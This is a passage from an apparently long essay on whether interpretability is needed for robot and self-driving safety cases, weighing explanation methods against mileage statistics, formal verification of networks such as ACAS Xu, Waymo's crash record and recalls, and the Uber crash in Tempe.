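From 2017 to 2021, DARPA's Explainable AI programme funded methods for explaining learned systems' decisions and tested many of them on users. David Gunning, who started the programme, and several colleagues reviewed the results in 2021. Users preferred systems that gave explanations with their decisions. But the explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to be useful, and they were most useful when the AI was wrong. The effort of interpreting them could also make performance worse.

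Those results suggest that an explanation can help a person decide whether to accept a particular answer. They provide much less evidence about whether the person can predict the next one. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review of experiments on explainable AI in which people performed very poorly with explanations, even when they reported greater understanding and trust. That combination is dangerous for a military robot, because soldiers may rely on the robot more without being better at noticing its mistakes.

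Saliency maps, a common way to explain networks that process images, highlight the parts of an image that seem to have influenced the output most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested several methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that shows how the network uses its learning should change greatly. With some methods the map hardly changed, which means it mostly reflected the image itself. Other methods passed the test.

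Even a good saliency map has the same limit as the picture of activity in the racing car's network. An engineer could not predict from the map whether the car would turn, or which way, if something covered the highlighted building.

### Looking inside robot models

Other researchers alter the activity inside a network and watch what the machine does, which can show what causes its behaviour. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) noted that researchers had done relatively little work on interpreting the neural networks in robots. Several studies have since examined vision-language-action models, which control robots by following written instructions.

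In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) describe a model that puts a can of soup in a basket on command. When they moved the basket 5 centimetres to the left, the model dropped the soup on the floor. To find out why, they recorded the activity inside several models during one task. They then gave each model a different scene and instruction, and at every step replaced part of its activity with the recording.

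In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated runs, a model called π0.5 repeated the movements of the recorded task. If the recording represented an idea such as "put the soup in the basket", the robot should have looked for the soup in the new scene instead. Two of the other four models repeated the recorded movements in only 52% and 57% of runs, so engineers cannot assume that a finding about one model applies to another.

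The researchers also tried this on a real robot arm running π0.5. They moved an object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during the recording. With the recorded activity in place, the arm reached for the old position in all 50 runs and either picked up whatever block was there or closed its gripper on nothing.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the models learn movements tied to fixed positions, and that this explains why small changes to a scene make them fail. The first conclusion has better support than the second. The recorded activity evidently contained the object's old position, but without it the model could work out the new position, and the same arm reached for the object there. An engineer couldn't use the experiment to predict which small changes would make the robot miss.

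The study also shows that a network may contain information without using it. A simple statistical model could identify, with over 99% accuracy, which type of instruction a network had received from the activity in its late layers. Yet when the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs. An engineer who found "do not" encoded in the network's activity could easily have predicted that the robot would obey.

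The models relied on instructions mainly when the scene did not make the task obvious. With no instruction, one model still succeeded in 96% of runs on a set of tasks where the visible objects made the task clear, but in only 12% on a set where they did not. This suggests that a robot in a familiar scene may do the usual task regardless of its instructions. But the researchers learned this by changing the instructions and watching the robot, which testers can also do with a black box.

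Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, changed the wording of instructions to two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They restored the original activity one layer at a time to see which layers carried the effect of the words. Swapping directions, such as "left" for "right", strongly changed the planned motion. Naming an object that was not in the scene changed it comparatively little, so a robot asked for a missing tool might act as if someone had asked for another object.

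This analysis locates where words affect the motion, but Wulff and Cangelosi say it does not establish whether the model interprets the words correctly. They also compared the exact method with a faster approximation that many researchers use. The results matched closely for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5, so engineers would have to check the approximation on each model before relying on it.

### What trained engineers with tools might do

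Supporters of readable controllers can fairly object that most participants in the STL studies were new to the logic and worked without the software that engineers use. Siu and colleagues accept that different training might help. They cite earlier research in which years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training, and they suggest learning from auditors and lawyers, who look for ways around rules. One participant in the second study did something similar by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted its opponents to catch it.

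Good tools can reveal flaws in an interpretable controller that tests miss. Bastani and colleagues used VIPER to produce a 31-node tree that played a simplified version of Pong perfectly in tests. They then looked for a way the tree could lose, using a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas. The solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it.

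Bastani and colleagues examined this case, found the situations in which the tree chose a bad move, and added a question at the top of the tree to handle them. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses the simplified game. Each check took less than five seconds. The tree's readable form helped with the repair because the engineers could change its response in those situations and leave the rest alone, which retraining a network does not allow.

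But the solver found the fault, and it needed an exact model of the game and definition of losing to do so. Software could check the capture-the-flag rules in the same way. Hurley and colleagues used a game with a clear winner to stand in for aims that are harder to define, such as watching out for nearby cyclists. A person has to judge whether formal rules express an aim like that properly. Participants did badly at this kind of judgement, and formal-methods experts did only slightly better.

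Tools might make the judgement easier too. Hurley and colleagues propose software that finds paths that only just obey the rules and shows them to a person, who would judge one path at a time instead of trying to imagine them all. Siu and colleagues suggest asking people to choose the best of several rule sets, which might reduce the tendency to approve whatever they are shown.

Engineers could also use the first of these ideas on a black box, by simulating the network many times and showing people the runs in which it came closest to failing. The main advantage of a readable controller would then be that its faults are easier to repair. A fair trial would give trained engineers the same tools and time to examine a readable controller and an opaque one that perform equally well, and count how many dangerous faults they find and fix in each. The trial could also show whether explanations of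 at most ten steps, DARPA's target for its CLARA programme, are short enough to help.

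## What tests and proofs show without understanding the controller

Engineers can gather evidence about a controller's safety without knowing how it reaches its decisions. They can run it for a long time and count the failures, or prove mathematically that its outputs stay within certain limits. Both methods work on a black box, so safety assurance needs interpretability mainly for what they cannot show.

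### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot has the same small chance p of a serious failure in every mile, and that no mile affects the next. Its chance of driving n miles without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

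By what statisticians call the rule of three, an engineer whose robot has driven 3,000 miles without a failure can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than once per 1,000 miles. This means that a robot with a worse failure rate would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time, not that this robot has a 95% chance of being that good.

Short records prove very little. The Jackal robots with learned planner settings completed all nine of their runs, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% per run. (For so few runs, the exact formula gives a slightly lower figure than 3/n.) A record with one failure can still support the same claim, but the 3 in the rule rises to about 4.7, so it takes over 50% more miles.

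### RAND's 275 million miles

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

3 ÷ (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If one person died along the way, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

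Showing that the cars are better than human drivers usually takes much longer. If H is the human death rate and λ is the true rate for the cars, the distance is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The two constants set the confidence at 95% and the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. For cars with a death rate 20% below the human one, the required distance is about 11 billion miles. For cars that are only 5% better, it is 215 billion, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates.

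Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before self-driving cars go on sale. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complains that their RAND report leaves out two earlier versions of this argument from aerospace. Butler and Finelli published one and Littlewood and Strigini the other, almost a quarter of a century before the report.

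### Fifty robots on a test range

Suppose an army has 50 robots and drives each of them 1,000 miles a month, or 600,000 miles a year in total. The table shows how long the fleet would have to run without a failure to support each of four claims. The first three use the RAND report's rates for American drivers.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Failure-free miles | Time for 50 robots |
|---|---|---|
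| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million | 458 years |
| At most 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million | 6.5 years |
| At most 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles | 1.6 million | 2.6 years |
| Fewer than one serious failure per 10,000 miles | 30,000 | 18 days |

The last claim is easy to test but not very demanding. A fleet that barely met it would have about five serious failures a month. By comparison, American drivers go more than 500,000 miles between reported crashes. The fleet's failure rate might be acceptable for a slow supply robot with nobody on board, but hard to accept for an armed vehicle moving among soldiers.

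All four figures assume that the software stays the same, that the test conditions match the conditions of use, and that nobody is trying to make the robots fail.

Software changes often. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, a filing with the US road-safety regulator, concerns Waymo robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses. The recall covers only software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to the release of 5 November, so miles driven before August are little evidence about the fault. If the army updated its robots every month and restarted its mileage count each time, it could never show a failure rate lower than one in about 17,000 miles. To keep the old miles, it would have to assume that no update had made the robots worse.

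Representative conditions are also hard to arrange. The 50 robots could cover 30,000 miles in 18 days by driving the same ten-mile loop a combined 3,000 times, but this would mostly provide evidence about that loop. To make the same claim separately for ten kinds of terrain, the army would need 30,000 clean miles on each, which would take the robots six months in total.

The third assumption fails in war. Suppose a certain painted pattern makes a robot swerve off the road, but a robot would encounter something like it by chance only once in 100 million miles. The army's tests would almost certainly miss it. An enemy who discovered the pattern could paint it on many roads, and the failure rate would then depend on how widely the enemy used it.

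### Waymo's driverless miles

The best evidence of this kind comes from public roads. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They were involved in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance, about 180 instead of more than 1,000. They were also involved in 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, about 3 instead of 58.

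To get these figures, Waymo counts every crash in which anyone was hurt, inside or outside its car, whoever was at fault. Its own crash data comes from the reports that NHTSA requires. The human rate comes from police records and mileage data for the same areas, with more weight on the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The comparison doesn't require knowing how Waymo's software is built.

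Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates people don't report to the police. This adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the company's cars would still have had roughly three-quarters fewer injury crashes. The reduction also varies with the kind of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected.

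In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, compared the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers. Companies have to report even tiny bumps, which human drivers usually don't, so the researchers read descriptions of crashes involving driverless cars from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged in each case whether a reasonable person would have told the police. By that standard, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below the human rate.

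IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers fewer miles, with 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million. The crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study's judgements are independent, but it relies on Waymo's own mileage figures.

Two analyses with different methods both found that Waymo's cars crash much less often than the average human driver in the same places. The average includes drunk and tired drivers, so the cars' advantage over a sober, attentive driver is probably smaller. The human rate also isn't adjusted for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. Analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

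The company also pools data from all its software releases, so the 82% figure describes a series of controllers rather than the one now on the road. In confusing situations, the cars can get advice from a human by radio. The record therefore reflects the performance of the controller and its remote helpers together, which makes it a poor guide to how a military robot would perform while an enemy is jamming its radio.

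The 271.3 million miles happens to be almost exactly RAND's figure for deaths, but that figure applies only if the software stays the same and no one is killed. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, and it says it has not yet driven far enough to detect a difference in the death rate.

### Closed lanes and school buses

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in April in which cars passed closure signs on ramps in Phoenix and entered construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated their software between 16 and 29 June, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

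The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, then three on 9 November. Another car appeared to try to get around police holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and a spokesperson for the state's motor vehicle department called them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

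Waymo filed two recalls that month, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo had no fix for it yet. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). NHTSA was also investigating whether the school-bus update had worked, since most of the known violations came after it.

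The autumn's closed-lane incidents don't affect the 82% figure, because the comparison excludes freeways and counts only crashes with injuries, and nobody was hurt in these incidents. But eleven entries without an injury are weak evidence that such entries are safe. By the exact version of the rule of three, the risk of injury could still be as high as 24% per entry.

Even a complete average could hide a problem like this. Suppose roadworks account for 1% of the injuries human drivers cause, and a car is ten times safer than a human driver everywhere except in roadworks, where it is ten times more dangerous. For every 1,000 injuries human drivers would cause, the car would cause 100 in roadworks and 99 elsewhere. It would cause about 80% fewer injuries overall, but road workers would face ten times the risk.

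NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes the flood recall earlier in the year, which began when an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Ellis and colleagues had used water as their example of something missing from a robot's training. Waymo's cars had driven well over 200 million miles by then, so high mileage does not ensure enough experience of each hazard.

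### Proving a property of a collision-avoidance network

The standard example of formal verification for neural networks is ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone how to turn to avoid other aircraft. An early version used a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers. Engineers therefore trained 45 small neural networks, totaling about 3 megabytes, to imitate the table.

Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both. It scores five possible pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. The system selects one of the 45 networks based on its previous advice and how soon the aircraft will be at the same height.

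Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote a solver that can prove properties of such networks. One property is that a network never chooses "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the drone. They defined that situation as follows:

- The other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away.
- It is within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead.
- Its heading is almost exactly opposite to the drone's.
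- The drone flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the other aircraft at 960 or more.

There are infinitely many combinations of numbers in these ranges, so no one can test them all. The solver instead uses the simple structure of the network's neurons, the small units that make up its layers. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once the solver has determined which case applies to each neuron, the network becomes a set of linear equations, which computers solve easily.

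A network with two neurons shows how this works. Suppose it sets a robot's speed from the distance d to the nearest obstacle, in metres:

h₁ = max(0, d − 1)

h₂ = max(0, d − 3)

speed = h₁ − 0.5h₂

An engineer wants to prove that the speed never exceeds 1 metre per second when the obstacle is within 2 metres. For every d from 0 to 2, d − 3 is negative, so h₂ is zero and the solver doesn't need to split it into cases. But d − 1 may be negative or positive, so the solver considers both:

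1. If d is at most 1, then h₁ is zero and the robot stands still.
2. If d is between 1 and 2, the speed is d − 1, which is at most 1.

The property holds in both cases, so it holds for every distance in the range. The solver uses all the network's weights, but nobody has to know what any of them means.

An ACAS Xu network has 300 such neurons, which could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex avoids nearly all of them by working out the range of each z, as in the example, and splitting a neuron into cases only when it can't make progress otherwise. In each case it looks for a counterexample, a situation in the stated range where "clear of conflict" gets the best score. Katz and colleagues checked this property on 42 of the networks, which took about 52,000 splits and eight hours of computing. The solver found no counterexample, so the property holds for all 42.

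For other properties, the solver either ran out of time or found a violation. In one case, the drone's last advice was to turn weakly left, and the other aircraft was far above or below. The network should have repeated that advice or reported no conflict, but the solver found an input for which the network did neither. A failed proof of this kind is also useful because it gives engineers an exact input to investigate.

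### From one decision to a whole flight

The head-on property is much narrower than it sounds. At the speeds in its definition, the two aircraft would meet in less than a second, so the proof covers only very late advice. It doesn't cover an aircraft 1,900 feet away, and it doesn't show that the network turns the drone the right way or that any turn would still help.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examines whole flights. It assumes perfect sensors, a drone that follows advice instantly, and another aircraft that flies straight. Even under these favorable conditions, the networks steer the drone into a collision in some situations. The networks had been proved to satisfy several properties about single decisions, but those properties did not guarantee collision avoidance. The result covers only the published prototype, not later versions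 of the system.

### How large a network engineers can verify

Katz and colleagues also proved that checking properties of such networks is NP-complete in general. No known method avoids exponential growth in computing time in the worst case. Practical limits depend on the property being checked as well as the size of the network.

When a network has only a few inputs, each varying over a wide range, as in ACAS Xu, solvers can handle hundreds of neurons and sometimes thousands. They can handle much larger image networks if the question is much narrower. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) describes a solver contest whose test problems included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The typical question there is whether the network's answer stays the same when the pixels of one picture change slightly.

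The dirt-track car's network is smaller than that, with ten million weights, so an engineer might be able to prove that the car's steering hardly changes if every pixel of a given image becomes slightly brighter or darker. This would rule out some adversarial examples near that image. The proof would not cover the next image, and the car takes 50 images a second. The vision-language model that Lu and colleagues used to set a planner's parameters is about 20 times larger than VGG-16.

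The main obstacle is stating the property to be proved, and faster solvers would not help with that. ACAS Xu receives distances and angles, so "straight ahead" is easy to write as a range of numbers. But nobody has a formula for the set of all camera images in which a pedestrian is standing in the road, so an engineer cannot state the claim that the car always stops for pedestrians precisely enough to prove it for the network.

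### Roads and battlefields

The public can therefore have good evidence that a self-driving car injures fewer people than human drivers do on ordinary city streets, even if nobody understands its controller. Most of that evidence arrives only after the cars are in service. Teoh and colleagues note that Waymo drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020. Driving that far without a serious failure would have shown only that such failures happened less than once per 25,000 miles, so the decision to start had to depend on other evidence. By 2024 the company was driving 20.9 million miles a year there.

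This gradual approach is possible on roads because the early risks are small and regulators can stop one part of a service without stopping the rest, as California did when it took Waymo off the freeways but left it on the streets. However, each new kind of road or weather needs its own record. The closed lanes show that a good record in one set of conditions does not transfer to another.

Armies can do something similar with supply robots on their own bases, and can support modest claims about them within weeks. But they can't build up a combat record in peacetime. During a war, the enemy may change methods faster than the miles accumulate, and each change makes the old miles less relevant. Even high mileage is therefore weak evidence that a learned controller will cope with an enemy.

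Proofs have an advantage here because they cover the worst input in their range, whether it arises by chance or an enemy chooses it. If engineers have proved that a robot slows down for every obstacle reading under 2 metres, an enemy cannot find an exception among those readings and would have to corrupt the sensor instead. So far, such proofs work for small networks with a few meaningful inputs, and for the verified monitors and backup controllers that engineers put around large networks.

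## What interpretability adds to a safety case

To make a safety case, engineers combine test records, proofs and safety monitors, each of which supports part of the claim that a robot is safe. Interpretability can contribute by exposing faults during development, supporting the claim that test results will carry over to new situations, helping an operator, and helping people investigate an accident. Other evidence can sometimes serve each of these purposes.

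### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this robot is acceptably safe when it carries supplies on the base's roads at up to 5 metres per second". Evidence consists of facts that people can trust, such as test results. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

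Engineers normally split the main claim into smaller ones that they can support separately. For the supply robot, these might be:

1. The robot stops for people in its path. The evidence is 3,000 staged encounters.
2. If the learned controller fails to stop, a separate monitor stops the robot. The evidence is a proof about the monitor and a set of braking tests.
3. The base's roads contain no other serious hazards. The evidence is a hazard analysis by people who know the base.
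4. The first three claims remain true after each software update. The evidence is a repeat of the tests on every release.

A reviewer can challenge any of these claims. For example, if the engineers tested the brakes only on dry roads, the second claim may not hold in winter.

This safety case does not require anyone to understand the controller. Lee and colleagues list seven families of evidence: empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal, operational and model-based. Interpretability matters most for mechanistic evidence, which concerns how a system works internally.

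AI strains older safety methods. A traditional safety case relies on engineers understanding how each component behaves, and it mostly stays valid until the design changes. Engineers can't trace a large neural network's behaviour to its parts in that way. If an outside supplier maintains the network, the supplier may also change it without the robot's owner deciding to.

### York's pattern for interpretability

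Engineers who want to rely on interpretability need to support that claim too. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, offer a reusable outline from the University of York. Its main claim is that a model is "sufficiently interpretable in the intended context", and it rests on three others:

- **Right method.** The method explains what someone needs to know, and its account is close enough to how the model really works.
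- **Right context.** The explanation reaches the right people, at the right time, in a place where they can use it.
- **Right format.** Those people can understand it.

Ward and Habli apply the outline to a system from the AI company DeepMind that diagnoses eye disease. One network turns a scan of the eye into a map of its tissues, and a second network turns the map into a diagnosis. Clinicians can compare the map with the scan, a task that resembles their normal work. Ward and Habli therefore consider the system's overall logic transparent, although nobody can interpret the inner workings of either network.

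That is a fair description, because the second network receives only the map. A clinician can see all the information behind the diagnosis, unlike an engineer studying UniAD, whose planner works from internal features. But the clinician still can't tell why the second network made a particular diagnosis from the map.

The pattern makes engineers specify who needs an explanation and why. Ward's *Interpretability requirements* notes that one project may need to explain accidents for legal reasons, while another can't tolerate an accident and needs to predict the system's behaviour. However, the pattern doesn't define a sufficient level of interpretability. It also supports only the claim that people can understand the model well enough for some purpose, which is one small part of showing that a robot is safe.

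Ward and Habli warn that even explanations that closely match a model's outputs can mislead people. Such explanations may miss the real causes or change greatly after a small change in the input, and several very different explanations may fit equally well. The claim that an explanation is in the right format also needs evidence, because people in the STL studies preferred rules in English but understood them no better.

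### Finding faults during development

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a neural network that predicts whether an intensive care patient on a ventilator will be ready to come off it within the next hour. Given one patient who is ready and one who isn't, the network ranks them correctly about 92% of the time, compared with about 83% for a simple statistical model that people can read. Jia and colleagues chose the network and used post hoc methods to examine it.

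Researchers were unsure whether to train a network on patients whom doctors had taken off the ventilator and then had to reconnect, so they trained one network with these patients and one without. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the two networks disagreed about some individuals. For one of them, the network trained with the extra patients wrongly predicted that the patient was ready to come off the ventilator.

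To find the training examples behind that error, they used influence functions. These estimate how the network's weights, θ, would change if one training example, z, counted slightly more:

θ_new = argmin_θ [(1 − ε) × (average loss on all examples) + ε × (loss on z)]

Here ε is a very small number, and the loss measures the network's error. If slightly increasing a training example's importance would greatly change the prediction, that example is worth checking. An engineer could use the same method on a terrain labeller that mistakes a pond for grass, and might find that someone had labelled several weed-covered ponds "grass".

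The method can find bad data without making the network readable. Testing could do much of the same job, because tests at ponds would reveal the error and further tests would show whether retraining had fixed it. Interpretability helps engineers find the cause faster and sometimes reveals a fault that no test has triggered. It adds little to some other checks. Jia and colleagues see no role for explanation methods in showing that engineers built the software correctly and that it gives repeatable results, because established software methods already do this.

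### Carrying test results over to new cases

Suppose the supply robot stops for all 3,000 people in its tests, but everyone is wearing a high-visibility vest. If its detector relies on the vests, the tests are no evidence that it will stop for a soldier in camouflage. If an engineer could establish that the detector relies on the shape of a human body, they would have more reason to expect the robot to stop for the soldier too.

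Jia and colleagues make a similar argument for their ventilator network. They rank its inputs by influence so that clinicians can check whether the predictions depend on medically relevant factors. They also suggest measuring how much an input must change to alter the prediction, since a network that needs a larger change is harder to fool. This second measure can be useful even if nobody understands why the prediction changes.

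Interpretability is harder to replace in a safety case than in development. Engineers could answer the question about camouflage by testing with it, but someone has to think of running those tests, and no proof can yet cover all images of people. Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by adding a laser-based monitor that stops the robot for any solid object, or allowing the robot only where everyone wears a vest. Neither solution works for a robot that has to tell soldiers from civilians in a city.

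Explanations are useful here only if they are correct. The experiments on robot models showed that a network can contain information it doesn't use. An engineer who suspects that the detector relies on vests should therefore ask some people to take theirs off and repeat the test. The result becomes the main evidence, and the explanation helps by suggesting what to test.

### Helping an operator

An explanation is most useful to an operator who has time to read it and enough knowledge to disagree with it. Farrell and colleagues describe DAISY, a prototype robot-assisted system for assessing emergency patients. It applies rules written by clinicians to a patient's vital signs and symptoms, then suggests diagnoses and tests. A clinician can examine the system's reasoning before making the final decision.

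A person supervising a moving vehicle rarely has time to study an explanation. Ward and Habli suggest that a self-driving vehicle may need to provide explanations only after an incident. During a drive, the operator mainly needs early warning that the machine is in trouble.

Regulators also want evidence that operators can intervene. Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, report on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for nuclear power and civil aviation. The evidence these bodies expected for inspection robots included guarantees that people can intervene when needed and documents describing how the robot makes decisions. To show that people can intervene, engineers could stage failures and count how often operators take over in time. With a clear warning and good training,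 operators can often do this without an explanation of the robot's behavior.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo with a modular driving system and a human operator in the driver's seat, was travelling at about 45 mph.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct the software's calculations. The table shows how the software classified the woman and where it predicted she would go.

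| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
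| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors had detected her early, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time her classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, several of which seemed to be standing still. Its designers also had not programmed it to expect that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian and observed her movement.

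The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back its braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car did not alert its operator when the delay began. After that second, the software calculated that even the hardest braking it was permitted could not prevent the collision. Its designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

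### Which fault mattered most

Because the records separate prediction from braking, we can estimate how much each fault contributed. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. From 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. It would have travelled about 26 metres in that time and another 16 before stopping, for a total of 42 metres.

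When the radar first detected the woman, the car was about 107 metres away. If the software had correctly predicted her path at any point until a little over two seconds before the impact, the car would have had enough room to stop. By the time the one-second delay began, it no longer did. Even if the car had started braking immediately, it would have hit her at more than 30 mph, because the software limited how quickly the braking could increase. With the higher limit Uber adopted after the crash, the speed would have been between 20 and 25 mph. The delay made the crash worse, but the failure to predict her path mattered more.

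The NTSB nevertheless identified the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators. The evidence about the operator came from phone records and a camera facing her seat, and investigators could have obtained both even if the car had used an end-to-end network.

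Engineers could also have found the software's weakness before the crash. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Operators had reported people crossing in the middle of the road and had been trained for it. Uber could read its own design and knew about the hazard, but it had no corporate safety plan and did not adequately manage the risk.

### What other evidence showed

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through a newer version of its software. That version kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and no longer delayed emergency braking. It correctly classified the woman from 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

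Engineers could run the same test on an end-to-end network and edit the recording, for instance by removing the bicycle, to see what affected the result. This might reveal that the network failed to anticipate a person's movement, but discovering that the software had discarded her earlier positions would be much harder. The readable design let investigators identify a specific fault and let Uber fix it. However, the replay does not show how much each change helped, because the new version contained other changes.

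The car had Volvo's emergency braking, but the two companies had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. They feared interference between the radars, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it may overstate the benefit. It is still good evidence that a second braking system might have saved her life, even if nobody understood the main controller. Readability was more useful afterwards, when engineers had to find and repair the fault. Uber later kept Volvo's emergency braking active during automated driving.

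### What the rules require

Rules for autonomous machines can require traceability, an explanation of how the machine makes decisions, or evidence of safety, such as tests. A machine can meet one of these requirements and fail the others. For example, a car with an end-to-end driving system, a complete data recorder and an excellent safety record would fail a strict requirement for explanation.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, requires thorough verification and realistic testing. It also calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. Those personnel may be the weapon's engineers, so the directive does not require a soldier to be able to follow every decision the weapon makes.

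According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, so parts of the 2023 text may already be out of date. US senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. That concern is more about demonstrated safety and human control than about explanation.

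Britain's JSP 936, the defence ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, puts the ministry's ethical principles for AI into practice. Two of these principles are that the relevant people must have an appropriate understanding of a system and its outputs, and that the system must be demonstrably reliable. The first comes closer to requiring an explanation than most rules for road vehicles do, but it doesn't specify how much understanding is appropriate. A commander might need to know when a robot is likely to fail without needing to know what its network calculates.

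The rules for road vehicles put more weight on demonstrated safety. Drafts of the UN regulation on automated driving systems require a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, tests, and reports on cars in service. They also require cars to record data, which supports traceability. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 industry specification for AI in road vehicles, calls for an evidence-based argument that the AI is safe enough for its function. Explanation methods can supply some of that evidence, but a manufacturer can also use tests and monitoring.

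The bodies at the British workshop also wanted many kinds of evidence, including documents about decision-making and tests showing that a robot's AI and its safety system are independent of each other. The independence requirement addresses a weakness of the Tempe car, which had no independent system that could brake when its main software failed.

### Whether reliability is enough

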